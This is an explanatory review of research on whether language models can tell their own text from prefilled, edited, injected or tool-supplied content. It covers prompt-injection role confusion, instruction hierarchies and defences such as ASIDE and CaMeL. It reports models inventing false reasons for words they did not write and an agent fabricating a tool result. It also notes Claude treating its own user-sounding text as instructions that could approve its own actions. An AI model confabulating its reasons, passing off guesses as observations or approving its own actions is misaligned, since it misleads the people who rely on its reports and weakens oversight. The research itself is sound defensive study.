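If someone edits a model's output, the role marker still attributes the edited words to the model. The model's only other clue is how well those words fit what it would have written.

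In the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026), 19 open models answered easy questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" Each time a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Each model had about 10,000 trials, with 100 questions and 100 replacement words, plus the phrase "Mandela effect".

Cetoli measured surprisal, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to a token just before it appeared. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was higher than in an unaltered answer, by 0.06 to 0.54 nats. A rise of 0.54 nats means that a typical token had about 58 per cent of its usual probability (e^−0.54 ≈ 0.58), and a rise of 0.06 means that it had about 94 per cent.

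The models' replies showed much less awareness of the change. Three of the 19 models also labelled all the replies, by majority vote. Depending on the model, between 1 and 46 per cent of replies said that a word was odd. Fewer than 0.1 per cent overall said that one word had replaced another, and no model exceeded 1.3 per cent. Most replies became repetitive or incoherent, or fixated on the odd word.

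Some models invented a reason for a word they hadn't written. Gemma 3 27B explained "scarf" by saying "I was trying to be playful". Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" and said it had meant to write "That's all!" Another model suggested that the user had made a typo. People do something similar when they explain a choice they didn't make.

The rise in surprisal is weak evidence that the models detected interference. A stray "scarf" makes the next few words harder to predict no matter who wrote it, and Cetoli didn't test the same odd words in a user's message. The models with the largest rise also weren't the ones that commented most often on the odd words. Surprisal rose by 0.40 nats in Mistral-Small-24B, but only 3 per cent of its replies called a word odd. In Qwen2.5-14B, it rose by 0.18 nats, and 46 per cent of replies called a word odd.

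The lack of reports is also hard to interpret. Nobody had told the models that a program might alter their output, and a typo is a more common cause of a strange word. The program also kept replacing "the" when a model tried to discuss the problem, producing sentences such as "Lantern is replaced with lantern". The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and some of the models ran in compressed form, so the results don't show what frontier models would do.

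### Edited reasoning

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned the models that someone might have changed their text. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B on difficult maths, science and general-knowledge questions. They altered half of the models' written reasoning, for example by inserting an irrelevant step or deleting the second half, and then asked each model whether its reasoning had changed.

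Guessing would be right half the time. The models generally did only a little better, often not by a statistically significant margin. In early experiments without the warning, they did no better than guessing.

Some of the edits replaced a model's whole reasoning with another model's reasoning about the same question. These edits come closest to testing whether a model can distinguish its own reasoning from another model's, because the replacement can make perfect sense. Accuracy was again modest at best.

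The models also looked for edits in another model's reasoning. If they knew their own reasoning well, they should have found edits to it more easily than edits to the other model's. No model's performance differed significantly between the two.

When the researchers told the models that one step had changed and asked which, the models found an inserted irrelevant step between 42.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time on one set of questions. They almost never found a reworded step or the place where a step was missing. This suggests that the models were noticing steps that looked out of place, which a careful reader could do with anyone's reasoning.

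Napa and colleagues expect closed frontier models to do better, but couldn't test them because their interfaces don't let outsiders replace the reasoning.

### Claude and other closed models

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models closer to the frontier by using prefills, which some closed models allow in their visible replies. A prefill is text that someone else puts in the model's turn, which the model then continues.

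The researchers began with harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept those where a model gave the same answer to seven versions of the question. They then inserted text arguing for the other option. Depending on the test, they presented this text as the model's reasoning, the start of its reply or an earlier reply. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had written all the text.

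Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9 and 35 per cent of these prefills and never flagged an unaltered conversation. Its average accuracy across altered and unaltered conversations was 55 to 68 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the most favourable set-up, it detected 95 per cent of inserted reasoning.

The model also often returned to its usual preference without reporting a prefill. This happened in 28 per cent of the trials in which the researchers had invented an earlier reply. The model might have noticed something it didn't report, or it might have given its usual answer because it still preferred indie games.

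The models used several cues that had little to do with remembering what they had written. Claude models detected inserted reasoning much more often after a different model had reworded it, so style mattered. In one set of coding sessions, the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned them as a clue. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all the coding sessions, including most of its own successful ones.

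In another test, 14 models read conversations from existing collections, in which the researchers had replaced some of the assistant's replies. Opus 4.6 did best. Given an original reply and a replacement, it would rate the replacement as more suspicious about 80 per cent of the time. But all the models read the same conversations, so the original replies weren't their own. The result shows that Opus 4.6 can tell when a reply doesn't belong in a conversation. When the researchers simply asked the models to continue the conversations, the models almost never mentioned the replacements.

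Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are a generation behind the Claude 5 models, which may do better. A model's activations may also contain more information about prefills than its answers reveal.

### Recognising text outside a conversation

Researchers have also shown models a text with no conversation around it and asked the models whether they wrote it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results from 2024 as inconsistent. Panickssery et al. found that models had some ability to tell their own text from that of people and other models, and that extra training could make them very good at it. Davidson et al. found no consistent ability, because models chose whichever answer seemed best to them. Laine et al. found that only some models did clearly better than chance.

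*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, which were among the strongest at the time but are now more than a year old. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Each model then read all the texts, including those by the other models, and said whether it had written each one.

On average, the models were right about 82 per cent of the short texts and 72 per cent of the long ones. Only a tenth of the texts were a model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would have been right 90 per cent of the time. That comparison is a little harsh, because a model can score below 90 per cent and still have some ability to recognise its own text. For example, a model that recognised 6 of its own 10 texts and wrongly claimed 18 of the other 90 would be right only 78 per cent of the time, but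 three times as likely to claim its own text as someone else's.

The models also did badly when they had to choose the author from a list of all ten. They were right 10 to 11 per cent of the time, and chance was 10 per cent. Between 94 and 98 per cent of their guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40 per cent of the texts. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves, depending on the length of the texts.

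Models' mistaken beliefs about themselves explain part of this. GPT-5 once ruled itself out as the author on the grounds that GPT-5 "isn't released yet". Another time, it leaned towards "no", reasoning that it shouldn't claim authorship without being certain. Models may therefore have more information about their own text than they use. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models are less uncertain about the next token when they read their own text than when they read another model's.

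A model that recognises its own style may still not know which words it wrote in the current conversation. Many models would answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, so a model has to identify the word's author by its place in the conversation rather than its style. Similarly, even if the agent that made up "212 orders" could pick out its own essays from thousands of others, it would still have to check whether that number came from a tool.

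## What inside a model could mark content as its own?

Text such as "Result: 212 orders" produces the same activations in a model whether the model sampled it or someone pasted it into the same place. But the model computes how likely each token is before that token arrives, so it could check whether the text is what it would have written.

### More certain about its own text

*From Simulation to Enaction*, by Asvin G. and Jack Lindsey, measures how uncertain models are about the next token as they read. The measure is entropy,

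H = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the probability of a possible next token and the sum runs over all of them. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, its entropy is about 0.06 nats. If it gives ten tokens 0.1 each, its entropy is about 2.3 nats.

Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, and each then read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If one model's answers had been easier to predict in general, the other four would also have had their lowest entropy on those answers. The pattern also held when all five models wrote as pirates, so it doesn't depend on their usual style.

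Llama 3.1 70B had lower entropy on its own text, even when that text was in the user's turn or had no role markers. Placing text in the assistant's turn lowered entropy further, whoever had written it. Entropy therefore carries some information that the role marker doesn't.

The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. It also depends on training. Versions of OLMo 3 32B from several training stages each read text they had written. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, was no more certain about its own text than about other text. After training on example replies, a difference appeared only in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of better and worse replies extended it to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning increased the difference.

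Lower entropy may occur because likely words lead to contexts where the next word is also easy to predict, so it doesn't have to mean that a model represents the text as its own.

### How surprisal changes certainty

To find out what lowers the entropy, Asvin G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed text and measured entropy before (H) and after (H′). They varied the token's surprisal, S. When a model samples a token itself, S is on average equal to H, so S − H is how much more surprising the token was than expected. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

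(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

The slope, a, was similar for a base model reading web text, a chat model reading web text and a chat model starting a reply. The constant, β, was near zero when either model read web text and strongly negative when the chat model started a reply.

As an invented example, suppose that a is 0.5 and H is 1 nat. With β = 0, a token with a surprisal of 1 leaves entropy at 1, and one with a surprisal of 2 raises it to 1.5. With β = −0.3, entropy after the same tokens is 0.7 and 1.2. A chat model starting a reply therefore becomes more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

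The researchers also found directions in Llama's activations that track the surprisal of the latest token. Pushing the activations towards high surprisal raised the model's entropy, and pushing them the other way lowered it. Other directions track entropy itself, but pushing along those hardly changed the entropy. So the model's representation of surprisal affects how certain it is, though the mechanism is unknown.

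This resembles the comparator in an animal's brain. But the comparator bases its predictions on the animal's own motor commands, whereas a language model predicts every token in the same way, including those from users and tools. A famous speech it has memorised will match its predictions almost perfectly, while an unlikely word it happened to sample will not. After a match, the comparator discounts the sensation, but the language model becomes more certain about what comes next.

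Surprisal also can't separate a well-calibrated guess from a real result. If a model splits its probability equally among 100 order counts, any count it samples has a surprisal of ln 100, about 4.6 nats, and so does the true count if it is one of the 100. Surprisal can distinguish the model's own text only where the model's predictions differ from what the other source would produce.

Asvin G. and Lindsey used simple questions and models well behind the frontier. They don't know how the signal behaves in an agent's context, where the model's own text alternates with files and tool results.

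### Reporting a prefill

A model could also use its earlier predictions when asked whether it wrote a reply. The researchers told Llama 3.1 70B that there was a 50 per cent chance that someone else had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer a question and then say whether this had happened. For instance, when asked to think of a food, it tended to say yes if someone had started its answer with "Haggis is".

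In one test, Llama chose a food freely, and the researchers then replaced the intermediate results it had stored for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". After the replacement, Llama wrongly reported that its answer had been prefilled. The researchers produced this error for all eight topics they tried. When someone had actually prefilled the answer with haggis, the same replacement made Llama accept the answer as its own. Across five topics, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" started between 0.56 and 0.99 and fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the others.

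The replacement worked even when the researchers made it just before the verdict, so Llama seems to compare the answer with the stored results only when it gives its verdict. The comparison doesn't appear to use surprisal. The verdict stayed the same when the researchers applied only the part of the change along the directions for surprisal and entropy, and the rest of the change had the full effect. If other models also process surprisal separately from this comparison, that could help explain why, in Cetoli's tests with swapped words, surprisal rose but the models almost never reported a swap.

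Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the stored results as an intention to write about a certain topic. But the replacement also changes the question the model looks back at. An answer about pizza doesn't fit "Describe haggis", so Llama may partly have been checking whether the answer fitted the question. That can't be the full explanation, because "Haggis is" does fit "Think of a food" and Llama still flagged it.

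The reasons models give for their verdicts aren't reliable evidence either. In one transcript, Llama's stated reason for flagging a prefill was that its first sentence was "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". Its instructions included looking for such signs. But replacing the stored results could reverse a verdict even when the wording of the answer stayed the same.

### Planting an intention

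In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey had already used a method called concept injection to find evidence of a similar check in Claude models. He recorded a model's activations when a user asked it to talk about a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words. The result is a direction that roughly represents bread. Adding this direction to the activations while the model reads something else injects the concept without changing the text.

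In one experiment, the user showed Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey put "bread", which was unrelated to the sentence, in Claude's reply, and the user then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept of bread while Claude was reading the sentence, Claude more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason. Injecting an unrelated word didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting bread after the reply.

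Here the question and the sentence stayed the same, so the result is better evidence that Claude uses its earlier state. It also shows that this check can easily be wrong, because the model accepts a word as its own if it fits what was active beforehand, and a word that someone else supplies may fit just as well.

The effect isn't general. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the experiment on Gemma 3 27B, a model that also reads images. They showed it a picture of an object and put the wrong name in its reply. Gemma disowned the wrong name 99 per cent of the time, and injecting the concept first led it to accept the name in at most 1.3 per cent of trials. The picture was still in its context, so Gemma may have checked the name against the picture instead.

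### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey also told models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" and would do so in half the trials, then asked whether they detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before mentioning the concept and named it correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first could have inferred it from its own output.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective layer and strength. None of the publicly released models reported an injection in 100 trials where nothing was injected. Random directions had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 detected only 9 out of 100.

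Claude usually didn't notice weak injections, while very strong ones dominated its answer. When Lindsey injected "dust" at high strength, Claude described "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as if it could see one.

Another test checked whether models confuse an injected concept with text. Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to say which word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. When the injection was moderately strong, Opus 4.1 could often do both. All the models did well above chance. Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising, since the words of a text and more abstract concepts may occupy different layers, or different directions within a layer. Even so, it would be useful for an agent to keep the two separate and be able to report either when asked.

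But injected concepts come from neither the input nor the model itself, and they never occur in training or normal use. An agent's own plan, by contrast, follows naturally from what came before, so a mechanism that detects odd activations might never respond to it.

### Answering yes, and noticing that something is odd

Injection might simply make models more likely to answer yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) checks for this by injecting concepts and asking questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes one such test, in which injection shifted Mistral-22B towards yes about as much on a control question as on the question about injected thoughts. But injection didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to Lindsey's unrelated questions.

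A bias can also affect only questions that resemble the real one. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At many layers, the models were as likely to report an injection when asked about another model as when asked about themselves. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than that, so the bias doesn't fully explain those reports.

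In Gemma 3 27B, some features (patterns of activity that researchers can measure and change) normally favour the answer "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that injected concepts activate many other features, which suppress the "no" features. When the researchers returned the "no" features to their usual activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent.

For 23.3 per cent of pairs of easily detected concepts, Gemma reported an injection both when its activations were pushed along the difference between the two concepts and when they were pushed in the exact opposite direction. If detection depended on a single direction that favours "yes", one of those pushes would have favoured "no".

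A model can notice an injection without knowing what was injected. At the best layer for detection, Qwen3-235B reported 53.9 per cent of injections, but it correctly named at most 13.9 per cent at any layer. Three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice something unusual and then guess what it is.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can tell if an unusual concept came from their activations or from the prompt. In some trials they injected a concept into the activations, and in others they only wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with the concept. When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often labeled the manipulated prompts as injections. When there was a third option for manipulated text, Llama did little better than chance and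 tended to choose injection, while Qwen mostly reported nothing unusual.

Both models could react to the disturbance but couldn't determine whether it came from the text or from their activations, which is a failure of source monitoring. It is also partly a failure of lookup, because the manipulating sentence was still in the context. Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach models the difference, and they don't conclude that models lack the ability altogether.

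Some other tests of self-knowledge have a more basic problem, which is that a model may be able to pass them using the input text alone. In these tests, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, show the model labeled examples, and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input alone, before the model had processed it, and it did as well as the model or better. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label. Lindsey's tests avoid this problem because the text is the same with and without an injection.

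All these models are older than the Claude 5 models, and several are much smaller. The measured rates may also understate what the models can do. In Gemma, removing the direction linked to refusing requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, though false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Adding a single trained vector raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. But training a model to report injections might not help it recognise an ordinary plan or guess as its own.

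### Seen or only thought?

Models that read images have a problem closer to the one people face, since an image and a concept can represent the same object. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested six such models with 4 to 35 billion parameters. They showed each model a picture, often a plain grey square, and asked what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was.

Only Gemma 3 27B reliably named injected concepts. In 35 per cent of trials with the grey picture, it detected the concept, named it and did not claim to see it. When the researchers injected the same concepts but asked only for the first word that came to mind, Gemma gave the right word just 3 per cent of the time. It reported an injection in 3 of the 972 trials that had none. Qwen3-VL-8B claimed to notice 61 per cent of injections but named only 3 per cent of the concepts, fewer than when it was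 asked for the first word that came to mind.

Gemma's success depended on small details of the test:

| Test with a grey picture | Reported an injection | Named the concept only as a thought | Reported seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 45% | 35% | 23% |
| Asked about the injection before the picture | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Used an introduction adapted from Lindsey's | 0% | 0% | 52% |
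| Injected the concept where the model processes the picture | 0% | 0% | 47% |

Gemma was also more likely to report seeing the injected concept in the picture when the injection was stronger. It never did so at half the standard strength, but did in 51 per cent of trials at twice the standard strength. Injections that strong sometimes disrupted the format of its answers.

People make a similar error when a vivid image crosses their reality threshold, but strength alone doesn't explain Gemma's answers. In the last row of the table, the injection was no stronger relative to the surrounding activations, yet Gemma never reported it as a thought. When the researchers added strong random noise in the same place, Gemma often did report an injection. Gemma seems to accept content as visual if it resembles the activity a real picture produces. This is closer to Gershman's discriminator, which learns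 what real states look like, than to a threshold on strength.

Correct reports fell from 35 to 3 per cent when the picture showed an object unrelated to the injected concept. In the threshold model of human perception, each pattern has its own signal, so an unrelated object shouldn't matter. To find where in the network the picture interferes, the researchers replaced its activations with those of the grey square partway through. Making the replacement by layer 15 of 62 restored correct reports to 33 per cent. From layer 25 on it was too late, and Gemma usually reported seeing the injected concept. Other models may work differently, since LLaVA-1.5-7B gave more correct reports with an object in view than without one.

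These errors also affect ordinary descriptions. The researchers injected objects into Gemma's processing of real photographs and asked for a caption, without mentioning injected thoughts. The caption included the injected object in 87 per cent of cases. When they asked whether the object was in the photograph, Gemma said yes at most 19 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent without an injection. A direct question may therefore not reveal that a model has mixed injected content into its description.

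### From the document or from memory?

A model can also give a correct answer without using the source it appears to rely on. If a user gives it a document that was in its training data and asks a question about it, the model might answer from memory, and that answer could be word for word the same as one based on the supplied copy.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, look for a difference inside the model. Their method, Computational Reality Monitoring, takes its name from Johnson and Raye's work on people. It runs the model twice, once with the document and once without, and measures how far the activations move:

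shift = (h with document − h without document) · v

Here h is a layer's activations at the last token, v is the direction in which they typically move, and the dot product measures only movement along v. A classifier then combines the shifts from several layers.

The classifier predicts whether a document was in a model's training data. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a random document from the training data above a random one from outside, so guessing would score 0.5. Across nine models, the classifier scored between 0.71 and 0.95, while methods that used only the probability the model assigned to the text scored at most 0.60.

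But this doesn't show which source the model used. The model may read a familiar document carefully, or answer from memory when the document is new. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the method as a first step.

The classifier may not be detecting training data either. In the main test, Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 counted as training data, and those from after February 2018 did not. The models came out years later, so they may have trained on both sets, and the classifier could be detecting differences between older and newer articles. Matching the passages by topic made little difference to the results, but it doesn't rule out this explanation.

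On another set of documents, the method did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to how the set was built, because they think its two groups come from different sources. Yet a difference in source would normally make the groups easier to tell apart. A better test would force the model to use either the document or its memory, so that the researchers know which one each reply came from.

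## Do role markers and separate input channels keep sources apart?

The program around a language model receives the user's message, runs the tools and collects the model's output through separate channels, so it can record the source of each piece of text as it arrives instead of inferring it. The hard part is passing that record to the model and getting the model to use it.

### From a list of messages to one stream

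Programs usually store a conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role, such as "user" or "assistant" (the model). According to Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates*, a chat template turns this list into a single sequence of tokens and puts role markers around each message in the format the model saw during training. Formats vary even between chat models built from the same base model, and a model does much worse with the wrong markers.

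The chat template usually ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying, because it is only predicting the next token. In a prefill, the developer's words come after this marker, so they are labeled as the model's.

Users of commercial services normally can't forge role markers. If someone types a marker's characters into a message, the provider's software can turn them into several ordinary tokens instead of the special marker token, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026). But a marker records the channel through which text arrived, not who wrote it, so a helper agent's invented report can pass for an observation.

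### Giving each role its own authority

A marker affects a model's behaviour only through training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from OpenAI, argued that models often gave a developer's instructions the same priority as text from strangers, and proposed training them to rank the two. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the company's current ranking, in which every instruction has an authority level and the higher level takes precedence in a conflict.

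Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, rank system messages above developer messages, then user messages, then tool results. They express the rule as a shrinking set of acceptable replies. B₀ contains every possible reply, and Cᵢ contains the replies that satisfy the i-th role's instructions, starting from the top:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any replies remain, otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose a developer asks for replies in JSON, a data format, the user asks for French, and a web page contains an instruction to use plain prose. The developer's instruction limits the model to JSON, and the user's limits it further to JSON in French. Plain prose fits neither limit, so the model should ignore the web page's instruction. Taken literally, though, the rule would let a web page add any instruction that doesn't conflict with higher-priority ones.

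Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to follow this ranking. In each task, a high-ranking message set an easy requirement, such as including a certain word. Another model wrote a lower-ranking message that conflicted with it, and a short program checked the reply. Some tasks looked forbidden but were allowed, so a model that refused everything would fail them. Training raised the average score across 16 tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. In ordinary chat, the share of replies that beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

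A model may score higher without having learned to use the markers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, ask whether such training teaches models to tell roles apart or only to recognise familiar triggers. Models may also learn to rely on a message's position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews evidence that models do much worse when instructions from different roles conflict, and that stating the ranking of roles in the prompt hardly helps. In one study it reviews, models responded more to social cues of authority than to the intended ranking.

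*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) also points out that developers fix a small set of roles during training. An agent that works with dozens of sources therefore has to group them all under a few labels.

Authority is also different from origin. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) gives the example of a system that requires an assistant to obey an authenticated permission checker. The checker's decision arrives as a tool result but has authority because the system delegated it. A document that merely claims to contain such a decision has none. Adding the model's own text makes the difference clearer:

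| Content | Came from | Should it direct the agent? | Is it evidence about the outside world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Outside | Yes | Sometimes |
| Web page | Outside | No | Yes, if the page is reliable |
| Permission checker's decision | Outside | Yes | Yes |
| Model's own plan | The model | Yes | No |
| Model's guess at a tool's result | The model | No | No |

Most methods for separating sources distinguish trusted from untrusted input. This can keep an agent from following instructions in a web page, but not from trusting a figure it generated itself, such as "212 orders".

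### Reading roles inside the model

A role marker in the input can have little lasting effect on a model's activations. It can also affect the activations without changing the model's behavior. Ye and colleagues built role probes to measure the effect on activations.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The researchers took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each one in the markers for five roles in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. They trained the probe to tell from the activations at each token which markers surrounded it. Because the words were the same in every version, the probe could use only the effect of the markers. In ordinary conversations, text marked as the user's also tends to sound like a user, so the probe might have learned the style instead.

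They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it replies. The table shows the average probability the probe gave to each text's original role:

| Text | Correct markers | No markers | All marked as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Model's replies | 96% | 92% | 92% |
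| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |

When all the text was marked as the user's, the probe gave the reasoning only a 2 per cent probability of being user text. The model seems to represent text marked as reasoning and text that sounds like reasoning in much the same way, and style has a stronger effect than the marker. Outsiders can exploit this confusion to give their text more authority than its marker allows.

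The researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations and four open models, this time marking everything as tool output. The probe still gave the users' messages a 76 to 88 per cent probability of being the user's, and at most a 20 per cent probability of being tool output. Each model had written the replies in its own version of the conversations, and the probe gave these an 85 to 98 per cent probability of being the assistant's. The probe's reading of who had written the text was correct here despite the wrong marker.

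This resembles Johnson and Raye's account of human memory, in which people infer a source from the qualities of what they remember. The model also has a label, but the qualities of the text seem to outweigh it. This kind of inference fails when an agent writes in someone else's style. If tool results work the same way, the model could mistake "Result: 212 orders" for a tool's output even when the text is in its own turn. Ye and colleagues describe a similar error in ordinary use. Claude sometimes writes something that sounds like a user's command, then treats it as a real instruction in later turns, which could lead an agent to approve its own actions.

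For system messages, position matters more than style. The researchers removed all markers from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly marked system message 100 tokens from the start. In gpt-oss-20b, the inserted message registered as a system message with a probability of only about 5 per cent, while the probability for unmarked text at the beginning approached 100 per cent.

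These results don't prove that the model loses the marker. The probe detects one kind of pattern, and information about the marker may survive in a part of the activations that it doesn't measure. When Li and colleagues kept a text the same and changed only its role, Qwen3.8-27B could use the marker to identify who had written it. The reasoning results may be unusually clear because gpt-oss-20b separates its roles better than most models.

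### Does the role reading affect behaviour?

Ye and colleagues also used the probe to predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow when a system message and a user message conflicted. In 160 such cases, the balance between the probe's system and user readings predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length and 0.5 for chance. The readings therefore partly predict behaviour, but they might only be correlated with its cause.

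Owain Mogford, a professional security tester, tried to settle this on a single consumer graphics card. He reproduced the direction of the main results, then pushed the model's activations along the probe's reasoning direction without changing the text. This hardly affected whether the model complied with requests it should have refused. But pushing along a direction chosen to change compliance also had little effect, so the method may have been too weak.

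Replacing a whole stretch of activations worked better, reducing compliance on 16 requests from 75 to 25 per cent, but a random change of the same size reduced it just as much. Mogford concluded that the question was still open, though about 95 per cent of the difference in activations between the more and less effective texts lay outside the directions the probe reads. One of the paper's authors replied that the probe measures a consequence of the model's internal role signal, not the signal itself. The author bases the causal claim on experiments that change the input instead.

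### Marking every token

Role markers appear only at the edges of a message, but a program can mark the source of a document throughout its text, for example by putting a symbol between words or encoding the text, as Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model then has to read around the symbols or decode the text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which neither prompting methods like this nor fine-tuning reliably separated instructions from data.

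Another option is to put the tag in the numbers that represent each token. A model begins by converting every token into an embedding, a list of numbers that is normally the same wherever the token came from. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second list that depends on the role:

final embedding = token embedding + role embedding

To take an invented example with two-number embeddings, suppose "delete" is (0.4, 0.2) and the role embedding for data is (0.1, −0.3). When "delete" appears in a document, the two are added to give (0.5, −0.1). The model learns the role embeddings during fine-tuning, and they add few parameters. The method improved accuracy under attack by up to 15.75 per cent on one benchmark and 18.68 per cent on another.

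The roles can divide text by something other than trust. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025), which extends the method with context-dependent signals, gives the example of separate roles for system, user, data and output. In that scheme, the model's own words carry a different tag from everything it observes, although the tag would still be wrong for a prefill.

Zverev and colleagues tag data by rotation instead. ASIDE takes the numbers in a data token's embedding two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

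(x, y) → (−y, x)

In the invented example, "delete" stays at (0.4, 0.2) in an instruction but becomes (−0.2, 0.4) in a document. The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters. It also leaves the distances between data tokens unchanged, which preserves much of what the model learned about how words relate.

The researchers compared the two methods with a model that had ordinary markers and a prompt explaining them. They fine-tuned every version on the same everyday instructions, with no examples of attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction either among the real instructions or in the data. A model scored well if it followed the instruction when it was among the real ones and ignored it when it was in the data.

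ASIDE raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary markers, depending on the model, and the models remained about as useful. Segment embeddings did not consistently improve the score. This may be because training without conflicting instructions did little to teach the models to use the added numbers, but ASIDE helped under the same conditions.

Another reason may be that a tag that is easy to read when it enters the model can become less distinct by the time the model produces its next word. In probes of Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier could separate instructions from data perfectly at the first layer with either method. In later layers, its accuracy with segment embeddings fell to roughly the level of ordinary markers, while its accuracy with ASIDE remained the highest.

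Zverev and colleagues also tested whether the rotation itself changes behaviour. In a model trained with ASIDE, they gave the misplaced instructions the embeddings of real instructions, without changing the words or anything else. The model then followed those instructions almost twice as often. This is more direct evidence than the role probes provide, because the researchers changed the rotation and saw the behaviour change.

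ASIDE's protection is far from complete. It reduced the average success rate of attacks from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one test of hidden instructions, but only from 45 to 36 per cent on another. For Llama 2 7B, the rate on the second test rose from 45.3 to 50.2 per cent. ASIDE also requires fine-tuning and a program that supplies the role of every token. The experiments covered only single exchanges with two roles, and models of up to 13 billion parameters. Further rotations could represent more roles, perhaps including the model's own output, but the paper leaves that for later work.

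Developers can combine these methods. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses both special markers and segment embeddings to distinguish five levels of authority.

A tag on input tokens doesn't automatically carry over to what the model concludes from them. If an agent reads an unreliable web page and writes a one-line summary, the program marks that line as the agent's own text, with no record that it came from the page.

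### Tracking values outside the model

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses ordinary software to keep track of where content came from. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to use two language models, one that plans and another that reads untrusted content. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how CaMeL adds a record of each value's source and who may read it, an idea from 1970s computer security research.

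Suppose the manager who asked about March orders used an agent built this way:

1. A planning model reads the request, but not the order file, and writes a short program. The program counts the March orders, compares the count with 200 and sends the email if the count is higher.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, opens the file. If the count is buried in text, a separate model with no access to tools extracts it.
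3. The interpreter stores the count as a variable, together with its source and permitted readers.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks its rules, such as whether the sales team may see information from this file.

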